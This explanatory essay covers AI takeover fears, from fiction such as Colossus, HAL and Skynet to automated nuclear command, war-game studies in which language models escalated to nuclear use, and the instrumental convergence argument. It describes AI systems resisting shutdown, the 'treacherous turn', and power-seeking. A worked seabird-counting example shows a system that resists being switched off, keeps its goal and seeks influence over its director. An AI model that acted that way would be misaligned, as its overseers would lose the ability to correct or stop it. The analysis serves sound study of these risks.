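In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American president gives a computer control of the country's nuclear missiles because it will be calmer and faster than any person. Its designer, Charles Forbin, seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can tamper with it. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine, Guardian, and the two computers demand a communications link.

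In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the American and Soviet governments cut the link between their defense computers, Colossus and Guardian, when they can no longer understand what the machines are exchanging. The computers respond by launching missiles, and one destroys a Soviet oil complex before the governments give in. Technicians then try to disarm the missiles secretly during routine maintenance, but Colossus notices and detonates warheads in their silos. Soviet agents also shoot and kill Guardian's designer on the machines' orders.

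Colossus acts on its makers' instruction to prevent war, not out of hatred. It concludes that human governments are the main obstacle, so it offers people peace under its rule and threatens them with destruction if they refuse. The story has no robot army because Colossus can enforce its rule with missiles.

In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the United States, the Soviet Union and China each build a computer to manage a world war too complicated for people. The machines join into one mind, AM, which kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures for more than a century. AM hates its makers because they gave it a mind but no way to live a life of its own. This motive is one of the most human in stories of the period, and it seems one of the least useful for understanding real machines.

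The computer in *WarGames* (1983) also threatens humanity without hating it. Officials find that many missile crews would not turn their keys when ordered to launch, so they replace the crews with a computer that has spent years simulating nuclear wars. A teenager breaks into it by telephone, thinking it belongs to a games company, and chooses to play Global Thermonuclear War. The computer plays to win. It shows a false Soviet attack on the military's warning screens, then searches for the codes to launch real missiles. It stops only after playing noughts and crosses against itself, and then simulating nuclear war, until it learns that neither side can win. President Reagan saw the film, and it influenced American policy on computer security.

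### The program that escapes

Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is less spectacular than these stories, but it may now be the most recognisable of them. A computer science student in Canada writes a program to break into other people's mainframes. He gives it a version of hunger, which drives it to acquire more computing capacity, and a version of fear, which drives it to avoid detection. He believes he has lost the program, but it keeps spreading over telephone lines and contacts him years later with abilities he never gave it.

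P-1 begins without a body or a weapon, and nobody puts it in charge of anything. It depends on staying hidden, whereas Radius and Colossus announce themselves. In "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), Arthur C. Clarke had already imagined a telephone network that becomes conscious and interferes with military systems, but Ryan paid more attention to how a program might move between machines.

### Skynet and the Matrix

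*The Terminator* (1984) combined these older ideas. Skynet commands nuclear weapons as Colossus does, its factories produce killers that pass for people as Dick's do, and the war continues among the ruins. Skynet's motive in the first film is simple. A soldier from the future explains that the new defence network came to see all people, not just the enemy, as a threat, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them.

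The sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), gives Skynet a better reason to attack Russia, because its operators have panicked and are trying to switch it off. The film also gives Skynet a commercial origin. An engineer designs a revolutionary processor by studying a damaged chip that he doesn't understand, and the military adopts the resulting system after computer-controlled bombers achieve a perfect record. As in *Colossus*, people give up control because the system performs well.

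*The Matrix* (1999) opens long after the machines have won. People blacked out the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, and the machines now draw energy from human bodies while keeping people's minds occupied with a simulated world. This would not work in practice, because a human body needs more energy in food than it gives back. The rebels in the film do not know which side attacked first. *The Animatrix*, a 2003 collection of short films, shows the conflict starting much as it does in Čapek's play. A household robot kills the owner who was going to scrap it, people massacre robots in response, and full-scale war comes later.

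| Work | The machines' motive | Their means | The human error | An early example of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | To be masters instead of servants | Numbers, military training, control of transport and radio | Selling robots to any army that orders them | Armed machine workers who turn on their owners |
| "Second Variety" (1953) | None beyond the weapon's purpose | Robots disguised as people who need help | Leaving factories to redesign weapons unsupervised | Weapons that improve themselves and deceive |
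| Berserker stories (from 1963) | A standing order to destroy life | Self-repairing warships | Giving an order that nobody can cancel | A weapon that outlives both sides |
| *Colossus* (1966; film 1970) | To prevent war, as instructed | Nuclear threats | Removing every means of switching it off | Rival defence systems that join forces |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | Hatred of its makers | The arsenals of three great powers | Handing a world war to computers | A machine that wants people to suffer |
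| *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) | More computing capacity, and safety from detection | Breaking into computers by telephone | Releasing a program with open-ended drives | A program that spreads secretly to survive |
| *WarGames* (1983) | To win a game | False warnings, then a search for launch codes | Replacing crews with a system that can't tell a game from war | A harmless instruction with a deadly result |
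| *The Terminator* (1984) | To remove a threat | Nuclear war, then robot killers | Trusting one system with the whole defence network | A future war fought partly in the past |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | To avoid being switched off | Provoking Russia into a counterattack | Copying a chip nobody understands, then panicking | An attempted shutdown that triggers the attack |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | Energy, and a docile population | A simulated world | Trying to starve the machines of sunlight | Control through an illusion people don't notice |

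The last column lists well-known early examples, some of which have obscure predecessors. The motives do not follow a neat progression. *Colossus* appeared a year before Ellison's story of pure hatred, and *WarGames* a year before the first *Terminator* film.

### Uprising as the other side of dominance

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works about AI, both fiction and non-fiction. They grouped the main themes into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

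| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI that fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against people |

In their account, control connects each hope with its fear. The last pair fits the plots above well. Governments in *R.U.R.* want stronger armies, and nearly every later machine in the first table starts out as part of a military system. A writer would have to explain at length how a robot gardener gained the power to seize the world, but a defence computer has that power from the start.

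*R.U.R.* is also about ease and obsolescence. Domin promises a life without work, but people stop having children because the world no longer needs humans, and they are in danger of dying out before any robot attacks them. This obsolescence is close to the quiet displacement that Butler described.

In a summary of a lecture at Cambridge, Dihal says that hope and fear come in pairs because the qualities a machine would need to fulfil people's hopes would also let it choose not to. This explanation applies most clearly to machines with human-like judgement, such as a robot soldier that must decide when to shoot. It applies less well to a berserker, which never chooses anything and is dangerous because it cannot reconsider.

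A survey of stories can't establish how likely any of these outcomes is. Cave and Dihal warn that such perceptions of AI may have little to do with the real technology, but argue that they can still influence how people develop, use and regulate it.

### What the revolt story assumes

The classic revolt requires machines that resent their treatment. Radius despises his masters because they only give orders, and AM hates its makers for creating it. Humans resent servitude partly because evolution shaped them to care about status, fairness and freedom, but an engineered system need not have those feelings. Researchers who worry about takeover therefore rarely base their arguments on resentment. The physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2015 that he worried about competence, not malice, and gave the example of people who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam without having anything against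 ants. Yoshua Bengio, who takes the loss of control very seriously, has complained that the *Terminator* films do not match what researchers understand about how people build AI.

The assumption that machines would unite against people is also hard to justify. Čapek's robots unite because they share a condition, as factory workers might. Two AI systems with different goals would have no particular reason to side with each other against people just because both are machines. In some of the stories, machines already oppose one another. Dick's robots arm against each other, and the hero of *Terminator 2* is a captured Terminator that protects a boy because people have reprogrammed it. Copies of a single system might well cooperate, but only because they had the same goals. Colossus and Guardian are a similar case, since their makers gave both the job of preventing war.

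The third assumption is a long war between soldiers and robots with bodies, which makes a good film. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned of a "good-story bias", the tendency to find a scenario more believable if it would make a good plot, and a good plot needs heroes with a chance of winning. A machine would have reason to wait if it expected to lose a war, and if it was capable enough to be sure of winning, it could probably use something faster than humanoid robots with rifles, such as a disease.

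This objection is stronger against *The Terminator* than against *R.U.R.* Skynet has to build an army after destroying most of the world's industry, whereas Čapek's robots already are the armies, so they can win within days. A takeover by force is more plausible when governments have already built and deployed the machines.

In many stories, a computer also becomes murderous as soon as it becomes conscious, though nothing about consciousness explains why it would.

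### What the stories got right

Even so, some of the ideas in these stories remain plausible without the resentment and the robot armies. The clearest is that a machine might resist being switched off. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL learns that the crew plan to disconnect it. It later admits to being afraid, but first it says that the mission is too important for the crew to jeopardize. A machine could reason this way without valuing its own life, because it could not finish its task if it were switched off. *Terminator 2* made a cruder form of the idea familiar to millions of people years before Omohundro stated it in general terms.

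Čapek found a more practical way to produce the same behaviour. Gall gives the robots pain, which he tells Helena is an automatic protection against damage. Asimov's Third Law has the same purpose, and in both cases people deliberately build in self-protection because broken robots cost money. When Gall later tells Radius that he will be killed and ground to powder, the robot trembles and sweats. Gall has also been making the robots more human by then, so the pain nerves are not the only cause. Still, a company could easily have good reasons to make a machine protect itself and forget that switching it off might count as damage.

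Several writers also saw that an instruction can be harmful when a machine follows it too well. Colossus does prevent war, and the computer in *WarGames* is trying to win the game the boy selected. Neither has developed an evil purpose; their makers left out things that seemed too obvious to mention, such as the freedom of the people Colossus protects.

The human decisions in these stories are often more convincing than the machines. In *R.U.R.*, universities petition for limits on robot production, but shareholders refuse and governments want more soldiers. When Helena asks why nobody has demanded a complete stop to production, Gall replies that people would stone anyone who tried, because robots are so convenient. The managers' reliance on the mail boat is just as believable. They treat its arrival as a sign of safety because it is easy to observe, but the sign fails because robots can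 run the boat as easily as people can.

Fiction deserves only limited credit for these ideas. Writers have produced hundreds of stories about dangerous machines, so a few were bound to resemble later research, and an author can make any machine win. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues more modestly that people can use fiction to test whether fears that seem far-fetched deserve a fair hearing, and that the public can examine frightening scenarios and dismiss the unfounded ones. It also concedes that stories of apocalypse may damage confidence in useful AI. Sceptics treat the whole fear as a product of such stories. Some researchers worry that AI models trained on these stories could learn to behave like the machines in them.

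Viewers of the *Terminator* films can reject the time travel and the metal skeletons and still ask why anyone would give a computer control of nuclear weapons before finding out what it would do when its operators tried to turn it off.

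## Machines are given command of weapons

A government may give a computer control of its weapons because it expects a rival to do the same, or because its officers can no longer react in time. Even a machine with no desires of its own, doing exactly what its designers specified, could then start a war that nobody chose. This version of the takeover fear depends less than others on theories about machine minds, and some of the evidence for it comes from military accidents.

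### Cade and Warwick on rivalry

The British writer C. Maxwell Cade set out the argument in 1966, the year D. F. Jones published *Colossus*. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) quotes the main passages. Cade reasoned that a machine with superhuman thinking ability would take a major national effort to build, so any government that paid for one would use it for major policy decisions. Limiting the machine's access to information would make its decisions worse, but setting no limits would in effect surrender the country to its judgment.

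Cade thought a nation led by a superior and unemotional intelligence would soon dominate its rivals. Other nations would have to accept "mechanical ministers" of their own or submit to a country that already had them. He expected this to end in a single dictatorship over the whole earth.

The dilemma is weaker than Cade makes it look, since a president who shows an adviser every secret can still reject the advice. His argument depends on the claim that a leader who stops to check the machine will lose to one who doesn't. That is plausible for shooting down a missile, but much less so for negotiating an alliance, where taking a few days to think does little harm. Cade also assumes that one machine-led state would win outright, but two evenly matched ones might settle into a standoff or reach an agreement.

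Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, applied similar reasoning to robots in *March of the Machines* (1997). He predicted that arms races would keep pushing armies towards more autonomous weapons and that governments would find this pressure hard to resist. He also thought that some machines able to modify themselves would drift towards a "will to survive", but his point about arms races doesn't depend on machines having that motive.

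The book had a mixed reception. According to its blurb, robots would have the brain power of cats within five years, and Warwick suggested that the chess computer Deep Blue had deliberately let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match. John Durant, reviewing it in the *New Statesman*, replied that computers express human power and do not threaten it. Two Russian reviewers, Medvedev and Aldasheva, argued that people could use other machines to fight any that rebelled. This is a reasonable answer to a rebellion, but it does not address an arms race, in which each side builds more machines because it fears the other's.

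### What the Cold War systems decided

The United States began automating its air defence in the 1950s because Soviet bombers would arrive too fast for people with telephones and plotting boards to track. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, entered service in 1958. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to IBM computers that weighed about 250 tons each, which combined them into one picture of the sky. Operators pointed light guns at the screen to select an aircraft, and officers relied on the computer's picture to decide whether to attack it. If they chose to intercept, the computer worked out a course and could send steering instructions straight to a fighter's autopilot.

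On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

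The following June, warning displays twice showed incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines before officers decided the figures made no sense. Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip.

In the best-known case, on the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite early-warning system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at the monitoring centre, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he had no proof. He thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as launches.

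Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning without his help, so the claim that he alone saved the world is exaggerated. But he used knowledge that nobody had programmed into the system, such as what a real first strike would probably look like.

In 1979 a person made the mistake and machine sensors exposed it, so these cases don't show that people are reliable and machines are not. In each case the officers had a second way to judge the warning and at least a few minutes to use it. An officer with only one screen and ten seconds would have done very little to prevent a mistake. The sample is also biased toward false alarms that were caught, because few people would have survived to study one that led to nuclear war.

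### Perimeter, the "Dead Hand"

Soviet planners feared an American strike that would kill their leaders before anyone could order retaliation. To be able to retaliate anyway, they built Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985. The journalist David Hoffman writes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that they considered a fully automatic version but built one that kept a few people in the launch process. Western writers often call the system the "Dead Hand" and describe it, less carefully, as a doomsday machine that would fire by itself.

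In Hoffman's account, the leadership would first have to activate the system during a crisis. Perimeter would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether its links to the high command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch would pass to a small group of duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. Those missiles could launch without their own crews, so hardly anyone was needed from then on.

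The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Some accounts describe a more automatic system than Hoffman does, and outsiders cannot check how it works today.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, defended it as a protection against haste. A leader who sees an uncertain warning has minutes to decide whether to fire before the enemy's missiles land. With Perimeter switched on, he can wait, because he knows retaliation will happen anyway. This is a strong argument for automation, and it contradicts the usual assumption that more automation means less time to think. But the officers in the bunker would have nobody to consult, so their judgment would rest almost entirely on sensor reports. Those reports could be false, as they were when Petrov's sensors reported five missiles that did not exist.

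### Reagan's question

In June 1983, President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer. A few days later he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in *Dark Territory* (2016).

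The inquiry led to National Security Decision Directive 145, which Reagan signed in September 1984. Because outsiders could get into government computers, the directive gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting them. Many in Congress disliked giving a spy agency influence over civilian computers, and a 1987 law gave responsibility for protecting those to the National Bureau of Standards.

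The directive addressed only the security failure that lets the boy dial in to the computer. By then, the film's government has already replaced its missile crews with that computer, which cannot distinguish a game from a war. Better security would have kept the boy out but would not have corrected that flaw.

### How two automated systems could escalate

A single automated weapon is fairly easy to test, but testing how it would interact with an enemy's is much harder, because neither side will show the other its software.

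Suppose two rival navies patrol a strait with uncrewed boats. Both program their boats to treat jamming as a likely prelude to attack and to respond by switching on their targeting radars. Both also let a boat fire at any vessel that aims a targeting radar at it, since a missile fired at close range leaves no time to ask for permission. One day a faulty transmitter on a fishing vessel jams a boat from the first navy. The boat switches on its radar, a boat from the second navy fires, and the others join in. The exchange lasts less than a minute, and the first report takes several minutes to reach either defence ministry.

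Each rule in the example is defensible, and no boat malfunctions. The ministers must then decide what the other side intended. Each government knows that its own boats followed defensive rules, so it has some reason to conclude that the enemy attacked on purpose. From there, people could escalate the conflict without help from machines.

Financial markets provide a real, though much milder, example. On 6 May 2010 trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. A futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds in the middle of the fall, and prices began to recover. Enemies have no exchange that can impose a pause on them, and each would worry that the other might use the pause to strike.

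No war has yet started this way. Navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles for more than forty years, and none has set off a wider conflict. But these guns have short ranges and mostly fire at objects about to hit the ship. The risk grows as governments give similar freedom to systems that can travel far and attack first.

### Language models in war games

Researchers have begun to test how AI systems behave when they make the larger decisions themselves. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put an AI agent in charge of each of eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. The same language model played all eight nations in each run. The team tested five models, all now obsolete: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat, and GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions and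 avoid harm.

Each day, every agent wrote down its private reasoning and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The agents were told that their actions would have real consequences, and their instructions did not mention a simulation. Each model played three scenarios ten times each. One began peacefully, one with an invasion and one with a cyberattack.

Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level *x* a score of 2^*x* − 4. A peaceful gesture scores −2, an ordinary action 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and a nuclear attack 60. The scale is somewhat arbitrary, since thirty peaceful gestures cancel one nuclear attack, but the team also published results for two other scales.

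All five models escalated at the start, and none reduced tension over the two weeks by a statistically significant amount. GPT-3.5's average score in the peaceful scenario rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Military strength grew for every model in every scenario, even though the agents could have disarmed. GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions and explained one strike by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did.

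*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. Their thirty options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

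Payne also added accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that model had information showing that the change was accidental.

Tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, were used in 95% of the games, and models threatened larger nuclear strikes in 76%. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves. Eight of the thirty options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn. According to the paper's main text, the accident rule caused the other two cases by pushing GPT-5.2 beyond the severe but lesser steps it had selected, although some of the footnotes describe these as the model's own choices.

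GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it was so cautious that it lost all four it played against other models. When it knew that the game would end on a certain turn, it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. Payne suspects that its training in restraint raised the threshold for violence without forbidding it, but says he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed.

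### What a model's choices show

The games can't show how likely a nuclear war is. A player who gives way in Payne's game loses, even though a real president may save millions of lives, including his own, by doing the same. Some scenarios also pushed players towards aggression by stating that the opportunity might not come again. Payne himself points out that no government has proposed letting a language model decide on a nuclear launch.

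Neither experiment included human players, so a high rate of nuclear use might partly reflect the rules of the game. Some indirect evidence suggests that people would behave differently. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious, and Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models acted more aggressively than national security experts. Payne adds that the human record covers only eighty years and includes no crisis in which a great power used nuclear weapons, so human restraint may be more fragile than it looks.

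The experiments are better evidence about how hard it is to test these systems. An evaluator who saw only GPT-5.2's games without deadlines would have called it safe, and perhaps too timid to be useful, but a real crisis has deadlines. Armies would presumably use specially trained systems instead of commercial chatbots, but they would have the same difficulty finding every circumstance that changes a system's behaviour.

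A model can also influence a war without launch authority. Rivera and colleagues warn that decisions about a conflict involve so much complex information that officials may come to rely on an AI adviser and approve its proposals with little thought, which would leave the adviser in charge in practice. This is close to what Cade described.

### The military case and its critics

Most of the current debate is about weapons far less powerful than nuclear ones, where the case for autonomy is much stronger. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a sea-skimming missile, and the ship would be lost if a person had to approve each shot.

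Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Many drones rely on a radio link to a pilot, and an enemy can make them useless by jamming it. A drone that can finish its attack alone can keep going after the link is lost, but its own side can then no longer order it to stop.

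Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines might make fewer mistakes because they don't panic or seek revenge. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. A machine might have read the data correctly. But automation has also caused disasters. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries, which relied heavily on automatic identification, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq.

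The average error rate is not the only thing that matters. Unlike a frightened gunner's single mistake, a fault in a widely used program can repeat the same error throughout a fleet until someone notices.

Critics also raise legal and moral objections. International law requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. It is hard to see how that person could weigh the harm to civilians in advance, except in an empty stretch of sea or desert. The UN human rights office also worries that such weapons will reach armed groups and criminals.

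Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) lists unlawful killings, biased algorithms and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible as objections to autonomous weapons. Each is a reason to restrict these weapons even if no machine ever escapes human control. The objections apply most strongly to weapons that target people and least to guns that shoot down missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross makes a similar distinction, urging states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably and to restrict the rest.

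### American policy in 2026

General Paul Selva, who used the phrase "the Terminator conundrum" in 2016, told senators in 2017 that he did not think it reasonable to let robots decide whether to take a human life. American policy was already looser. A Pentagon directive issued in 2012 and revised in 2023 requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to a more basic gap, the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons".

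President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026. His memo tells the department to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) adds that the memo calls for systems that people can steer and control. The department does not appear to have published the new directive by late November. Its wording will matter because a weapon could respect the chain of command, obeying only lawful commanders, and still leave them no time to exercise judgment.

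In June, Bloomberg uncovered revised American targeting doctrine. According to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's report that should be read with some caution, the doctrine openly warns that the speed of future combat and the progress of America's adversaries may force the armed forces to begin using fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official said that the technology in use today does not select and attack targets by itself.

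On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and said that war was changing faster than the process that supports it. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) describes the command as still a concept, which the Pentagon hopes to turn into a working organisation by October 2027. The law firm also thinks the Pentagon wants autonomous systems to supplement the existing services, not replace them.

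### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the department considered lawful. In March 2026 he declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. AP describes the label as a protection against sabotage by foreign adversaries.

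Anthropic sued, and two courts ruled differently. In August a federal judge in California rejected the designation under one law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the court found the designation was an unconstitutional attempt to punish the company for speaking publicly about AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

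The difference lies partly in the wording of the laws. The first concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The appeals court therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. One of the three judges disagreed and would have required malicious intent under the second law too.

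The Pentagon mainly worried that Claude might refuse to cooperate. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the government gave evidence that the model had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that a refusal during an operation could cost lives, and the court found this fear reasonable.

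MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the department has since stopped using the company's products. Anthropic has challenged the appeals ruling. The courts have not decided whether fully autonomous weapons are safe. The dispute shows that a supplier can refuse to support such weapons, and that the government can respond by excluding it.

An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight, but a military that removes every source of refusal loses a possible check on bad orders and bad data. Petrov provided such a check because he doubted the warning system he was told to monitor.

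### International agreements

Governments have come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. This was a step forward, since China had not said so jointly with the United States before. But the statement is not a treaty and provides no means of inspection. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so AI could still produce the warning or the list of options that a president relies on. In each false alarm described above, the warning was what failed.

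Talks on other autonomous weapons have moved slowly for more than a decade. They are held under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons that works by consensus, so a few states can hold up the rest. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. By the middle of the convention's review conference in November, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

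The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts now have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Armies are unlikely to wait, so any agreement will probably have to deal with weapons that several states already use and do not want to give up.

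### A catastrophe but not yet a takeover

A war that automated systems started or enlarged could kill more people than any in history, but it would not be an AI takeover unless the machines held power afterwards. In the example of the two navies, the boats carry out their instructions and stop when they run out of targets. Even after a nuclear exchange, the survivors would live under whatever human governments remained. Such a war might be an existential catastrophe if civilisation never recovered, although RAND researchers think it would be very hard to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons.

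Autonomous forces that obey one leader are a separate danger, because that leader could use them in a coup.

Handing command to machines becomes a takeover only if people can't take it back. On Cade's argument, this could happen without the machines rebelling. A state that relies on machine commanders may be unable to switch them off, even for a day, without giving its rival's machines the advantage. People in both countries might want their human generals back, but neither government would dare to switch off its machines first. The two governments could in principle agree to do it together, but each would need to check that the other had complied, which would be hard because software is much easier to hide than missiles.

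## A machine would seek power as a means to its goal

Most researchers who fear a takeover today worry that power would be useful to a machine with almost any goal. They don't expect machines to resent people as Radius and AM do. Scientists put together the argument about power over roughly seventy years.

### From Turing to Russell

In 1951, Alan Turing predicted that machines would take control. His only reason was that he expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long, and he did not explain why they would use their ability to rule.

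Norbert Wiener gave part of an explanation in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (1960). He argued that designers could no longer count on foreseeing what their machines would do, since a draughts program had already learned to beat its programmer. A fast machine might also finish acting before anyone could stop it, so its makers had to be sure they had given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Wiener imagined a machine that learns strategy from war games and wins on points at the cost of the nation's survival. This machine is dangerous because its goal is badly stated, but it does not yet seek power.

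The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, explained how machines might get far ahead of people by designing their own successors. He outlined the idea in 1959 and named it an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, when he said the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

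In 1970 Good considered the suggestion that people could switch off the power. He replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing well-paid older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed and eventually imprisoned. Good concludes that people should watch a machine's "motivation" as they watch a politician's. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints the passage. The plan he describes needs no violence until the end, but people would have to follow the machine's advice for years without becoming suspicious.

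Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, made a similar point in 1993 about locking up a machine. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with helpful advice that would happen to set them free. People could refuse to listen to such a machine, but then they would have little reason to keep it.

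Steve Omohundro stated the general claim in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), using a chess-playing robot as his example. He argued that unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being switched off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against imagining an AI as a kind or cruel person. He wrote that an AI might neither love nor hate people, but could use the atoms they are made of for something else.

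Nick Bostrom combined these ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014). His *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might have making paperclips as its only goal. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that machines with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak to avoid being corrected, then stops behaving well once it is strong. If this is possible, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

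In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, traced the danger to the usual method of building AI, in which engineers build a machine to achieve a fixed objective. This works only if the objective leaves nothing out. He imagined a superintelligent system that must cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. He proposed building machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it from human behaviour. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their decision would be evidence that it was about to do something they disliked.

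### Instrumental convergence in one example

Suppose a museum gives a very capable AI system the sole goal of counting the seabirds on a remote island as accurately as possible. The system predicts the result of each action it could take and chooses the one that should produce the most accurate count.

1. With more cameras it would miss fewer birds, so money to buy cameras is useful.
2. With more computing power it could tell similar species apart, so computing power is useful too.
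3. If the museum switches it off in August, it will miss the birds that arrive in September. It can count better if it keeps running.
4. If the director gives it the job of counting seals instead, the bird count will suffer. It therefore has a reason to keep its present goal.
5. The director controls the money, the computers and the off switch, so influence over the director would help with all of these.

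The steps would be much the same whether the goal were to count seals, win at chess or cure a disease, which is what *convergence* means. They are *instrumental* because the system would take them only to help it reach its goal.

None of these steps requires feelings. A chess program protects its king without fearing death, and the counting system could protect its power supply in the same way. It also doesn't need to hate the director, just as Hawking's dam builders don't hate ants.

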